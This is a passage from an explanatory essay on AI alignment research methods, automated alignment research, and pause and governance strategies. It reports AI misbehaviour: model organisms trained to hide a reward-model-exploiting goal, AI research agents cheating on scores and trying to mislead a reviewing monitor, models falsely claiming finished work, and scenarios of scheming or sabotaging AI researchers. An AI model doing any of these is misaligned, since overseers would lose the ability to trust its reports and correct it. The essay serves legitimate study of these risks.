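× (how relevant today's work is to the early one ÷ how relevant it is to the late one)
× (total work by the late deadline ÷ total work by the early one).

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare an early scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, with a late one, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. Their median estimates for the three factors in the comparison were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work aimed at the early scenario was about three times as valuable, although that scenario seemed much less likely.

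His second model reverses this result. It assumes that work today attracts more people later, so that a 1 percent lead in total effort lasts until the deadline. The value of work then depends on how much each problem has already received, regardless of the time available. With the median estimates, work for the early scenario is worth about two thirds as much as work for the late one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be between the two models. The individual estimates also varied so much that the first model's ratio ranges from about 0.1 when the lowest are combined to about 150 when the highest are.

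The argument still applies now that many researchers think in years rather than decades. Suppose the field in the earlier example has a 30 percent chance of having five years left, for a total of 20,000 researcher-years, and a 70 percent chance of having twenty, for a total of 50,000. If today's work is equally relevant to both, the ratio is (30/70) × (50/20), or about 1.1, so the early deadline deserves slightly more attention even though it is less than half as likely.

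This fails if the early case is hopeless. If alignment needs at least 30,000 researcher-years, no extra technical work will solve it within five years at that pace, and people who want to help should try to delay the deadline instead. Cotton-Barratt also points out that if the early scenario doesn't happen, which is the more likely outcome, early work will look like a waste of time.

### Playing to your outs

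Aiming at an early deadline means planning for a case that probably won't occur. Some people plan for success in the same way, even when it is unlikely. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a player's outs are the cards that could still win a game she is losing. Suppose she will lose next turn unless she draws the one card in twenty that wins. She can spend her last resources on losing less badly, or save them so she can use that card if she draws it. She should save them, even though this will fail 95 percent of the time.

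*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) recommends this attitude to people who think AI will probably cause human extinction. The argument for it is sound. The player's choice makes no difference in situations where she loses whatever she does, so she can ignore those situations when she compares her options. Researchers can similarly choose between two projects by comparing how they would perform in the cases where success is still possible.

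Ladish was replying to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", a mostly serious essay published on April Fools' Day in 2022. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed, and proposed that people aim to raise the log odds of survival. On that scale, every doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress, however low they start. Ladish agreed with the strategy but found the name demotivating.

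Yudkowsky had also warned against a mistake that playing to your outs could encourage. People learn an unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and plan as if it were false, then do the same with the next one. He thought that even if one such assumption could be justified, a second could not be, and that people usually don't count how many they have made.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a researcher assumes that AI companies will cooperate and that a certain method of reading a model's goals will work. If each has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, both are true in only 9 percent of cases. A plan that needs both, and works half the time when they are true, has a 4.5 percent chance of success. A plan that needs neither and has a 6 percent chance is better, but the researcher will reject it because, with both assumptions taken as true, the first plan appears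 to have a 50 percent chance. Five such assumptions would all be true in only about one case in 400.

Ladish responds by separating "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must work for people to avoid extinction. He expects any successful plan to need several things to go right, and thinks it reasonable to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely. This is consistent with the arithmetic as long as the researcher keeps the other probabilities in the calculation. If success needs two independent conditions, each 30 percent likely, raising one to 40 percent raises the chance of success from 9 to 12 percent. A researcher who treated the other condition as certain would think the same work added 10 percentage points instead of 3.

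When a plan has several necessary parts, people often advise starting with the hardest, but the time each test takes matters too. Suppose a plan has two parts, each with a 30 percent chance of working, and one takes a year to test while the other takes five. Starting with the quick test takes 2.5 years on average, because the long one is needed only if the first part works. Starting with the long test takes 5.3 years on average. In general, the best part to test first is the one with the lowest ratio of testing time to probability of failure.

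Several commenters objected that a Magic player can list her outs, while nobody knows all the ways in which alignment might succeed. The objection matters most for plans that do damage. Suppose somebody believes that a reckless scheme with a 2 percent chance is the only hope, and the scheme would destroy the trust between researchers and AI companies. If that trust offered a 5 percent chance through some route this person hadn't thought of, the scheme lowers the chance of survival by 3 percentage points. Ladish replied that playing to your outs doesn't justify bad plans, and that somebody who can't see any outs should spend the time looking for them.

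## How can researchers make progress when they cannot observe success?

Alignment researchers may get no clear sign that they have succeeded. The systems that worry them most don't exist yet, so nobody can try a method on them. Once such a system exists, a good test result may be weak evidence of success if the system can tell that it is being tested.

Trial and error may also stop working. When an ordinary machine-learning system fails, people work out why, change the training and run it again. *The hard core of alignment is robustifying RL* argues that a superintelligence would prevent people from repeating this process. Human preferences are too complicated to write down, so a system has to learn them by acting and getting feedback, and only a competent system can learn much that way. But a competent system can also interfere with the people correcting it. If it becomes competent before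 it cares what they want, it may stop them from finishing the correction.

### Knowledge about systems that don't exist yet

Alignment researchers test predictions on current models, as scientists do, and build things, watch them fail and improve them, as engineers do. But each result also needs an argument that it will hold for much more capable systems, and nobody can check that argument yet. So researchers also borrow from theoretical computer science, where people routinely prove things about programs that nobody has written.

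For example, they can study how common the exceptions to a rule are. The simplex algorithm, which businesses use for tasks such as scheduling deliveries, is fast in practice, although certain inputs make it take exponentially long. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the slow inputs are so isolated that a small random change to one usually produces a fast one. Alex Turner and colleagues proved something similar about goals. In a class of simplified decision problems, if you take any goal and swap around which outcomes it values, most of the resulting goals favour keeping options open, which includes not being switched off. The theorem covers systems that nobody has built, and critics can see where to challenge it. Developers don't pick goals at random, so training might reliably find the rare exceptions.

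Computer scientists can also show that a problem has no solution by comparing it with an easier one. If solving the harder problem would also solve the easier one, and the easier one has no solution, then neither does the harder one. Suppose researchers showed that no method can keep a powerful AI on a fixed target. This would rule out keeping it on human values, which change, only if a moving target is at least as hard to follow as a fixed one. People can dispute that, because a system that expects its target to move might keep asking people what the target is.

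A third kind of result rules out an argument without settling the question. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved that a family of techniques cannot determine whether P equals NP, so later researchers knew not to rely on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, has a similar use. It blocks the argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what people want and therefore do it, but it doesn't show that AI will be misaligned.

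### Searching for the case where a method fails

Paul Christiano developed a way to work on alignment that doesn't require advanced AI. He proposes a training method, tries to describe a plausible situation in which it would produce a misaligned system, changes the method to handle it, and repeats the process. He wants a method for which nobody can think of a plausible failure.

In 2021 he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu applied this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to reveal what it knows. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and stick a photograph of it in front of the camera. The AI may know that the diamond has gone, but the people watching the video do not. The search for a solution then goes roughly like this:

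1. Train a second program, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" Use examples where people know the answer.
2. This can fail because the reporter may learn to predict what a person watching the video would say. It will give the same answers as an honest reporter on every example that people labelled correctly, and will be wrong only when the camera has fooled them.
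3. Penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that imitating a person takes more machinery than reporting what the AI knows.
4. This can fail too. If the AI's concepts are very different from ours, translating them may be more complicated than imitating a person.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu tried several other repairs and found a counterexample to each. Searching for counterexamples takes few resources, and it exposes a flaw before anyone has built a system that could exploit it. Its main weakness is that it may lead researchers to reject a proposal that would work on every system people will actually train. A proposal may also survive only because nobody has thought of the right counterexample.

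### Learning from a failed proof

The step at which a proof fails can show researchers which assumption to drop. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an AI that acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and asked whether it could build a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The successor will do whatever it proves to be safe. Before building it, the AI must therefore prove that anything the successor proves is true.
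2. If both use the same axioms, the AI has to vouch for its own axioms.
3. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. A consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.
4. The AI would therefore have to find all of its successor's proofs in advance, which would make the successor pointless.

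The difficulty comes from requiring certainty. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues dropped that requirement and designed a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It can come to rely on its own future estimates because it does not treat them as certain. But the program is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Researchers can also drop the wrong assumption, since a proof of a true claim may fail because the technique was too weak.

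### Planting a fault on purpose

Biologists study human diseases in mice and fruit flies. Similarly, alignment researchers train an AI system to have a known fault so that they can study it and test remedies. They call such a system a model organism. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger strongly recommends model organisms because they restore the missing feedback. Researchers know what is wrong with the system, so they can tell whether a remedy has worked.

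In 2025 Samuel Marks, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and tested whether auditors could find it. They wrote documents describing 52 invented quirks of the reward models that score chatbots, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting most of the quirks. It also began to exploit the others, which it had only read about, so it had apparently learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it not to admit to this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three of them found the hidden goal. The fourth team could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or its training data.

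This is encouraging for developers, who have that kind of access, and less so for outside auditors, who often don't. But the sample is very small. Even if teams like these succeeded only 30 percent of the time, at least three of four would succeed in about 8 percent of such experiments.

The main weakness of model organisms is that researchers have to plant a fault they already understand, and a fault that arises by itself may be harder to find. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody must judge how relevant each experiment is to the real system, and that experts may disagree with no way to settle it. Hubinger wants the next model organisms to reproduce the danger that worries him most, training on long tasks.

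### Starting with an easier version

Researchers can also get feedback by replacing the problem with an easier one that has a clear answer. Soares gives the example of building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This problem leaves out most of what makes human values difficult. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, whereas truthfulness depends on what people believe and what counts as misleading them. Soares thinks nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue even diamond. If he is right, plans that rely on making such an AI truthful are attempting a harder problem before anyone has solved the easier one.

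Researchers can experiment with a different simplification, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model stands in for people and a stronger one for the superintelligence they will have to supervise. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the strong model scores 0 if it ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. For example, if the teacher is 60 percent accurate and the strong model could have reached 90 percent with correct answers, reaching 75 percent earns a score of 0.5.

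Any easier version of the problem may leave out what made the original hard. In these experiments, the researchers have the correct answers and the strong model is not trying to deceive anyone, but both conditions may fail with a superintelligence.

### Do most researchers avoid the hard part?

Soares argued in 2022 that nearly all alignment plans avoid what he considers the central difficulty. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants. But once people could accumulate knowledge in books and traditions, they became far more capable without any change in their genes, and used some of that knowledge to invent birth control. An AI might likewise gain abilities that its training did not produce and cannot correct.

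Soares applies this to eliciting latent knowledge. A reporter might read an early model well but fail to follow it once it starts using new concepts. If the reporter becomes capable enough to keep up, people have to make sure the reporter itself stays honest. Soares is more favourable to research on whether different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts, because it might let people find a concept in a mind unlike their own. He acknowledges that he probably misrepresents some of the plans he criticises.

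His argument is only as strong as the case for a sharp left turn. If abilities grow smoothly, as Garriga-Alonso and Leike expect, developers will have time to adjust a reporter as the model changes. He can fairly criticize a plan for ignoring a sharp left turn, but the plan may still work if no such turn happens.

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth tries to explain why researchers would avoid hard problems without intending to. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In his examples, Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work, while Bob studies debate between AIs, produces some small results, and gets another grant. Wentworth also thinks people "flinch" from a hard problem within seconds of seeing it, then find a reason to work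 on something else.

The selection effect could be large. Suppose 50 newcomers choose a hard problem and 50 choose an easy one, and each year half of the first group leaves but a tenth of the second does. After three years, about 6 people are working on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one, so 85 percent of the field is on the easy problem even though no one decided that it matters more. Wentworth concedes that the easy problem could still be the right one to work on, and his explanation fits the numbers equally well in either case.

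One reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth describes is simply good prioritisation, since people should work where they can make progress, and complained that he explains disagreement by diagnosing his opponents. Another found the description of flinching insightful but thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of someone with a physics PhD and letting them form a separate community. That would help only if the field lacks skill, and it would not change the incentives that pushed Alice out.

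Adam Shimi defends partial work in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thinks the field is making progress, because science usually advances through ideas that are partly wrong. For example, Copernicus's model of the solar system did not at first predict observations as well as the older one it replaced. Shimi disagrees with parts of how Christiano and his colleagues framed the problem of latent knowledge, and with every solution they proposed, but he values the problem because it made people either attempt a solution or explain exactly why they thought there was none.

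Commenters raised two good objections. First, plenty of ideas that looked like garbage really were garbage, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones are. Second, a bad idea in physics is worthwhile if it turns out to be useful for anything, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that help with one particular problem, possibly before a deadline.

Shimi and Wentworth agree more than they seem to. Wentworth's Alice also learned why eliciting latent knowledge is hard, which is the kind of result Shimi values. Funders could fix part of the problem Wentworth describes by paying people like Alice for clear accounts of failure.

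Hubinger thinks the hard problems have barely appeared, and he wants experiments that reproduce some of their features now. This seems the most useful position because it lets researchers judge an experiment by which of those features it reproduces. A test that catches crude cheating in a chatbot reproduces few of them, while Hubinger's proposed experiments on long tasks would reproduce more.

Partial work can also do harm. *What just happened?* accuses alignment researchers of helping to advance AI itself, and says that a "pragmatic" approach to alignment let the leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". Training on human feedback fits the accusation, since alignment researchers helped invent it and it made chatbots a successful product. A mistake that speeds up AI progress may be productive for science and still leave less time to solve alignment.

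### Letting AI do the research

The main hope at AI companies is that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. Carlsmith gives the argument for this in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). AI systems are starting to speed up the development of better AI. If safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few, it will fall behind unless little of it is needed.

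Carlsmith therefore proposes an intermediate goal of building an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do that research too. So if people could eventually solve the whole problem alone, they could also build the AI researcher. They might be able to build it even if they could not solve the whole problem alone.

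He describes several ways in which this could fail:

- The AI researcher works well, but no amount of research at that level is enough, or the developer allows too little time or computing power for it.
- The AI could do the research but is scheming. It sabotages the work, or deliberately does it badly.
- The AI isn't scheming, but people can't get its best work out of it. There may be too few examples of good alignment research to train it on, or nobody may put in the tedious effort of adapting it to the task.
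- People can't tell good research from bad, so training rewards work that flatters their opinions or games their tests.

Carlsmith pays most attention to the last of these, because some research is much easier to judge than the rest. Research is easiest to judge when it aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats. Ordinary experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of judging it, because a wrong explanation tends to lead to wrong predictions. He worries most about what he calls conceptual research, such as deciding which dangers to plan for or whether a safety argument is sound, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing. He hopes to automate experimental work first, then use it to find better ways of judging the rest.

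Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, adds a category for work that directly makes a particular system more aligned, such as writing its training data. He thinks people should track the three types separately, partly because a subtly misaligned AI could do different amounts of damage in each.

### What AI researchers have achieved so far

Anthropic gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days improving the best known methods and reached a score of 0.23. After five more days and a combined 800 hours of work, the copies of Claude reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which they had worked on. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its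 normal training system. Anthropic tested only one method this way, so the failure may not be typical, but it suggests that the copies had partly exploited peculiarities of two small models.

They also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

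*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a later experiment in which agents tried to fix ten actual faults, including flattery, deception and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and looked at the score. They repeated this process for up to two days. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several tests. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

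For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

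The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours to write a proposal but never saw a score or got a second try. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If the scores of 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top method would look about 8 points better than it was. The result on the test that the agents never saw is better evidence, because luck on one test doesn't carry over to another.

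In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65 percent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. Companies hope to have models help align better ones, and this trial is a small example of that. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on that same audit, so part of the gain may not extend beyond it.

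Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that they reported as a success, but the monitor that looked for cheating was also a Claude model, and the count excludes any cheating it missed.

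Both experiments are strong evidence that AI can improve a score that people have chosen. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) argues for delegating as many such tasks as possible, even to AIs that people don't trust, because anyone can check the score. People would then have more time to decide which scores are worth improving. The missing feedback matters most for that decision, and neither experiment tested whether AI can make it well.

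### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could lead to disaster even if no AI is scheming. The research would ultimately produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to be dangerous. If that estimate is wrong, people may release the system before they discover the error.

They expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training rewards research that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike anything a person would do. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. Current models already misreport difficult work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5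 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

Even correct papers can together lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose we think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the papers are worthless when the theory is wrong, the chance of scheming is about 5 percent, or fifty times higher. Copies of one AI are likely to share blind spots because they share their training, so an eleventh paper from them would hardly help.

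Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but gives four reasons why people must keep working on the hard problems themselves:

1. Automation will be gradual, so people may still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive.
2. Somebody has to align the AI researcher first, which may already require solving some of those problems.
3. People who have never worked on a problem can't explain to an AI what they need, or judge how well it is doing.
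4. If companies are racing, there may be too little time to leave everything until the end.

For problems with a clear score, the results so far weaken the first reason, because the agents needed hardly any guidance. The results strengthen the third, because the agents' success depended on people choosing the ten faults and building the tests. Hubinger's second reason is the most serious, because it could make the plan circular. Carlsmith answers that the AI researcher only has to match human experts and may not be a schemer, so people have a much better chance of checking its work than a superintelligence's.

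Researchers can test some of this now. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the same results. Bowkis and colleagues propose hiding errors in a large collection of research papers and measuring how many a second team finds with AI assistance. A high detection rate would be good news, but the test would cover only errors that somebody knew how to plant.

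## What should developers and governments do if a solution may never come?

Nobody knows whether human or AI researchers will solve alignment in time, or at all, but developers and governments still have to decide what to do. The debate is mostly about four strategies.

| Strategy | What has to be true | Cost if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Continue and adapt | People can solve alignment as they go, or will notice in time that they can't | Somebody builds a system that nobody can control |
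| Stop until alignment is solved | A solution exists, people can find it without more powerful AI, and everyone stops | People lose AI's benefits for good, or less careful developers take the lead |
| Build only what can be made safe | Safe kinds of AI are useful enough that nobody builds the other kinds | Careful developers lose business and the dangerous systems arrive anyway |
| Strengthen society | Institutions can survive the failures that occur | A system more capable than its opponents defeats the defences |

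### Continue and adapt

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) treats the difficulty of making advanced AI safe as unknown, and describes three scenarios:

1. Optimistic: existing techniques are already largely sufficient. The main dangers are misuse, job losses and shifts in power between countries.
2. Intermediate: AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
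3. Pessimistic: nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build one.

Anthropic aimed most of its research at the intermediate scenario, where it expected to make the most difference. In the pessimistic one, it would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous AI. If the problem proved nearly that hard, Anthropic might instead push for a halt while researchers worked on safety. It also argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models, because the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.

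The plan depends on noticing the pessimistic scenario in time. Anthropic acknowledged that this scenario might look like the optimistic one until somebody builds a very powerful system. It planned to treat the failure of its safety techniques as a key sign that the problem is insoluble, but such failure is weak evidence, as the earlier worked example showed. The people who would have to warn everyone would also have a lot to lose. Andy Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, objects that the company's founders, funders and employees face enormous incentives to speed up, and that the essay never discusses them.

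Anthropic is now more cautious about speed but still rejects stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes people can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he explained that he wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used it well.

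The steps Anthropic has taken would add much less time than that. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that an AI nobody can stop is six more generations away, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. On the same assumption, that would add 12 to 18 months, which is roughly what he says researchers need, although companies could still make progress in other ways during each wait.

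Anthropic has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. In *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan, Parekh (2026) notes that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors apparently did not expect these measures to cost much.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

A company can also set a deadline. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining work.

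The team lasted ten months. It published the first weak-to-strong experiments, which Anthropic's copies of Claude later improved on. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its other members elsewhere. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Nobody had a good basis for choosing four years. In the worked example, a field with 10,000 researcher-years behind it that adds 2,000 a year has about an 8 percent chance of success in four years. A deadline can still be useful for a problem of unknown difficulty, but only if missing it has consequences. OpenAI said it hoped the team's findings would help people plan if the team failed, but it did not promise to stop building more powerful systems. The team also broke up long before the deadline, so we can learn little from its end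 about how hard alignment is, but more about how reliable an internal promise is when products compete for the same computers. A stronger commitment would let an outside body hold the computing budget and decide whether the company may continue.

### Stop until it is solved

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on research, including mathematical work such as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's attempt to show how an AI could trust its successor. In 2020 it announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. By January 2024 it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and had put policy and public communication first. Großmann quotes a 2026 call for the world to "stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved alignment.

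Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and then forget. If he is right, "until" could mean for ever.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, has a narrower aim. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. The ban would cost less than a halt to all AI development because companies could go on building and selling weaker systems. It also requires scientific consensus on safety, which is a lower standard than proof.

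In his November interview with Patel, Christiano argued that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, a condition people could meet without solving alignment. He fears that AI will improve itself very quickly, and that a company will then see its models going wrong but be unable to slow down, because China could steal the technology and carry on. Better security would make a later pause possible, which is useful whether alignment is easy, hard or impossible.

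Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that partly avoids the common objection that one company can't achieve anything by stopping alone. One leading company stops its capability research, defines the pause in whatever way suits its own teams, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If no other company follows, it resumes, so it risks only the ground it loses in the meantime. Irving does not think it would be easier to get companies to promise in advance to pause if others do, because each would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do.

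The writer Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes campaigns that focus on getting people to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", according to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as early as they can, then use their lead to make it safer before a rival catches up. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this is in practice the same plan as that of people who just want their own side to win, because both groups think they are the good guys and conclude that they should accelerate.

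The fallback also works only if the problem can be solved within the lead. In the worked example, a six-month lead would add 1,000 researcher-years and give roughly a 1 percent chance of success. AI systems doing the research could make those months far more productive, but the careful company would have to trust them when their alignment was most in doubt.

### What a pause would cost

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. To roughly weigh such benefits against the risk, suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the about 60 million deaths each year, but building it now has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected loss from building it is 800 million lives, about as many as it would save in 27 years. If the risk were 1 percent, then in less than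 three years a ban would allow more deaths than it was expected to prevent.

This leaves out future generations, which strengthens the case for waiting. It also assumes that weaker AI would not prevent any of those deaths, which makes waiting look worse than it is. And if nobody can align superintelligence, most of its benefits were probably never available. People would therefore lose the most from a permanent ban if a solution existed and they never found it, or found it and failed to recognise it.

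Competition between developers is a more immediate difficulty. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that a pause by one company alone would only change which company was ahead. OpenAI, by contrast, said that week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, as Chan and O'Brien reported in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development* (2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that by September the leaders of several of the largest AI companies had joined the calls for a slowdown. If companies wait for governments and governments wait for each other, a slowdown may not happen even if everyone favours one.

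Enforcement may be harder still. Anthropic points out that people can conceal a training run much more easily than a missile silo, that chips and electricity have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continues could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but they needed decades to build the necessary systems and trust. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) adds that detecting a violation would not be enough, because nobody could force a large, powerful country to comply. It also says that an effective pause would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing.

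Better algorithms would make a treaty harder to enforce each year. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system halved annually, inspectors would have to find data centres about a thousand times smaller after ten years. A pause on algorithmic progress, like the one Christiano proposes, would slow this trend, but algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips.

Researchers also disagree about whether they could use extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models an almost endless gold mine. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly argues, in *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, that existing models could keep researchers busy for decades. For example, nobody has fully explained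 why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users in 2023. Amodei concludes that companies should slow down, while the website concludes that they can stop. The need for models to study is therefore a weak reason to build stronger ones now.

People would still have to decide when to end a pause. A commenter on *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replies that developers who carry on have the same problem, since they need to know whether it is safe to continue. If researchers discovered during a pause that they needed stronger models, they could resume slowly. People can end a pause that has lasted too long, but they may be unable to recover from building a superintelligence too early.

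### Build only what can be made safe

Governments could allow the kinds of AI that people know how to control and ban the rest. Großmann lists an agent restricted to approved actions as one example of a target that people can specify explicitly. A program that predicts protein shapes can speed up medicine without running a company or choosing its own projects.

A more ambitious option is a very capable system that isn't an agent. Bengio and colleagues proposed one in 2025, called Scientist AI. It would generate theories to explain what it observes, assign them probabilities, and use them to answer questions, but it would have no goals of its own. It could also supervise an agent by estimating, before each action, the probability that the action would cause harm. A simple rule would block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. Hubinger has observed that models trained purely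 to predict text have so far remained predictors, which is some evidence that such a system is possible.

But anyone could turn such a system into an agent. A user could ask which action is most likely to make him rich, carry it out, report what happened, and ask again. A short program could do this thousands of times an hour. The developer would have to control how people use the system as well as how it works. Malicious users can also do harm with narrow systems. Großmann cites a mathematical model by Mattsson and colleagues in which an AI cannot tell honest users from malicious ones, so any advice that fully helps honest users also helps malicious ones.

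Competition is the greater obstacle, because agents are so useful. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, largely because Claude was writing it. Anthropic says this overstates the productivity gain, but few companies would voluntarily give up even a much smaller gain. If five leading developers each had an 80 percent chance of holding back and decided independently, the chance that all five would hold back is 33 percent.

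The strategy therefore needs a law, which would face some of the same enforcement problems as a pause. But it should be easier to pass and to keep than a pause, because people would give up less. Anyone who could get cures for cancer from a system without goals would have less reason to build a dangerous one secretly.

### Strengthen society

Großmann recommends limiting the harm from AI now rather than waiting for a solution. Developers and institutions should monitor AI's effects continuously instead of certifying a system once, keep whoever deploys an agent identifiable and accountable, and prepare to respond together when something goes wrong. For example, if agents began to flood a public agency with applications, developers and the agency would work out a remedy directly.

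In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also want many defences, with alignment as only one of them. They think resilience is the most neglected defence and must become central. They take AI's potential to transform society seriously, but expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves. If so, institutions will have some time to adapt.

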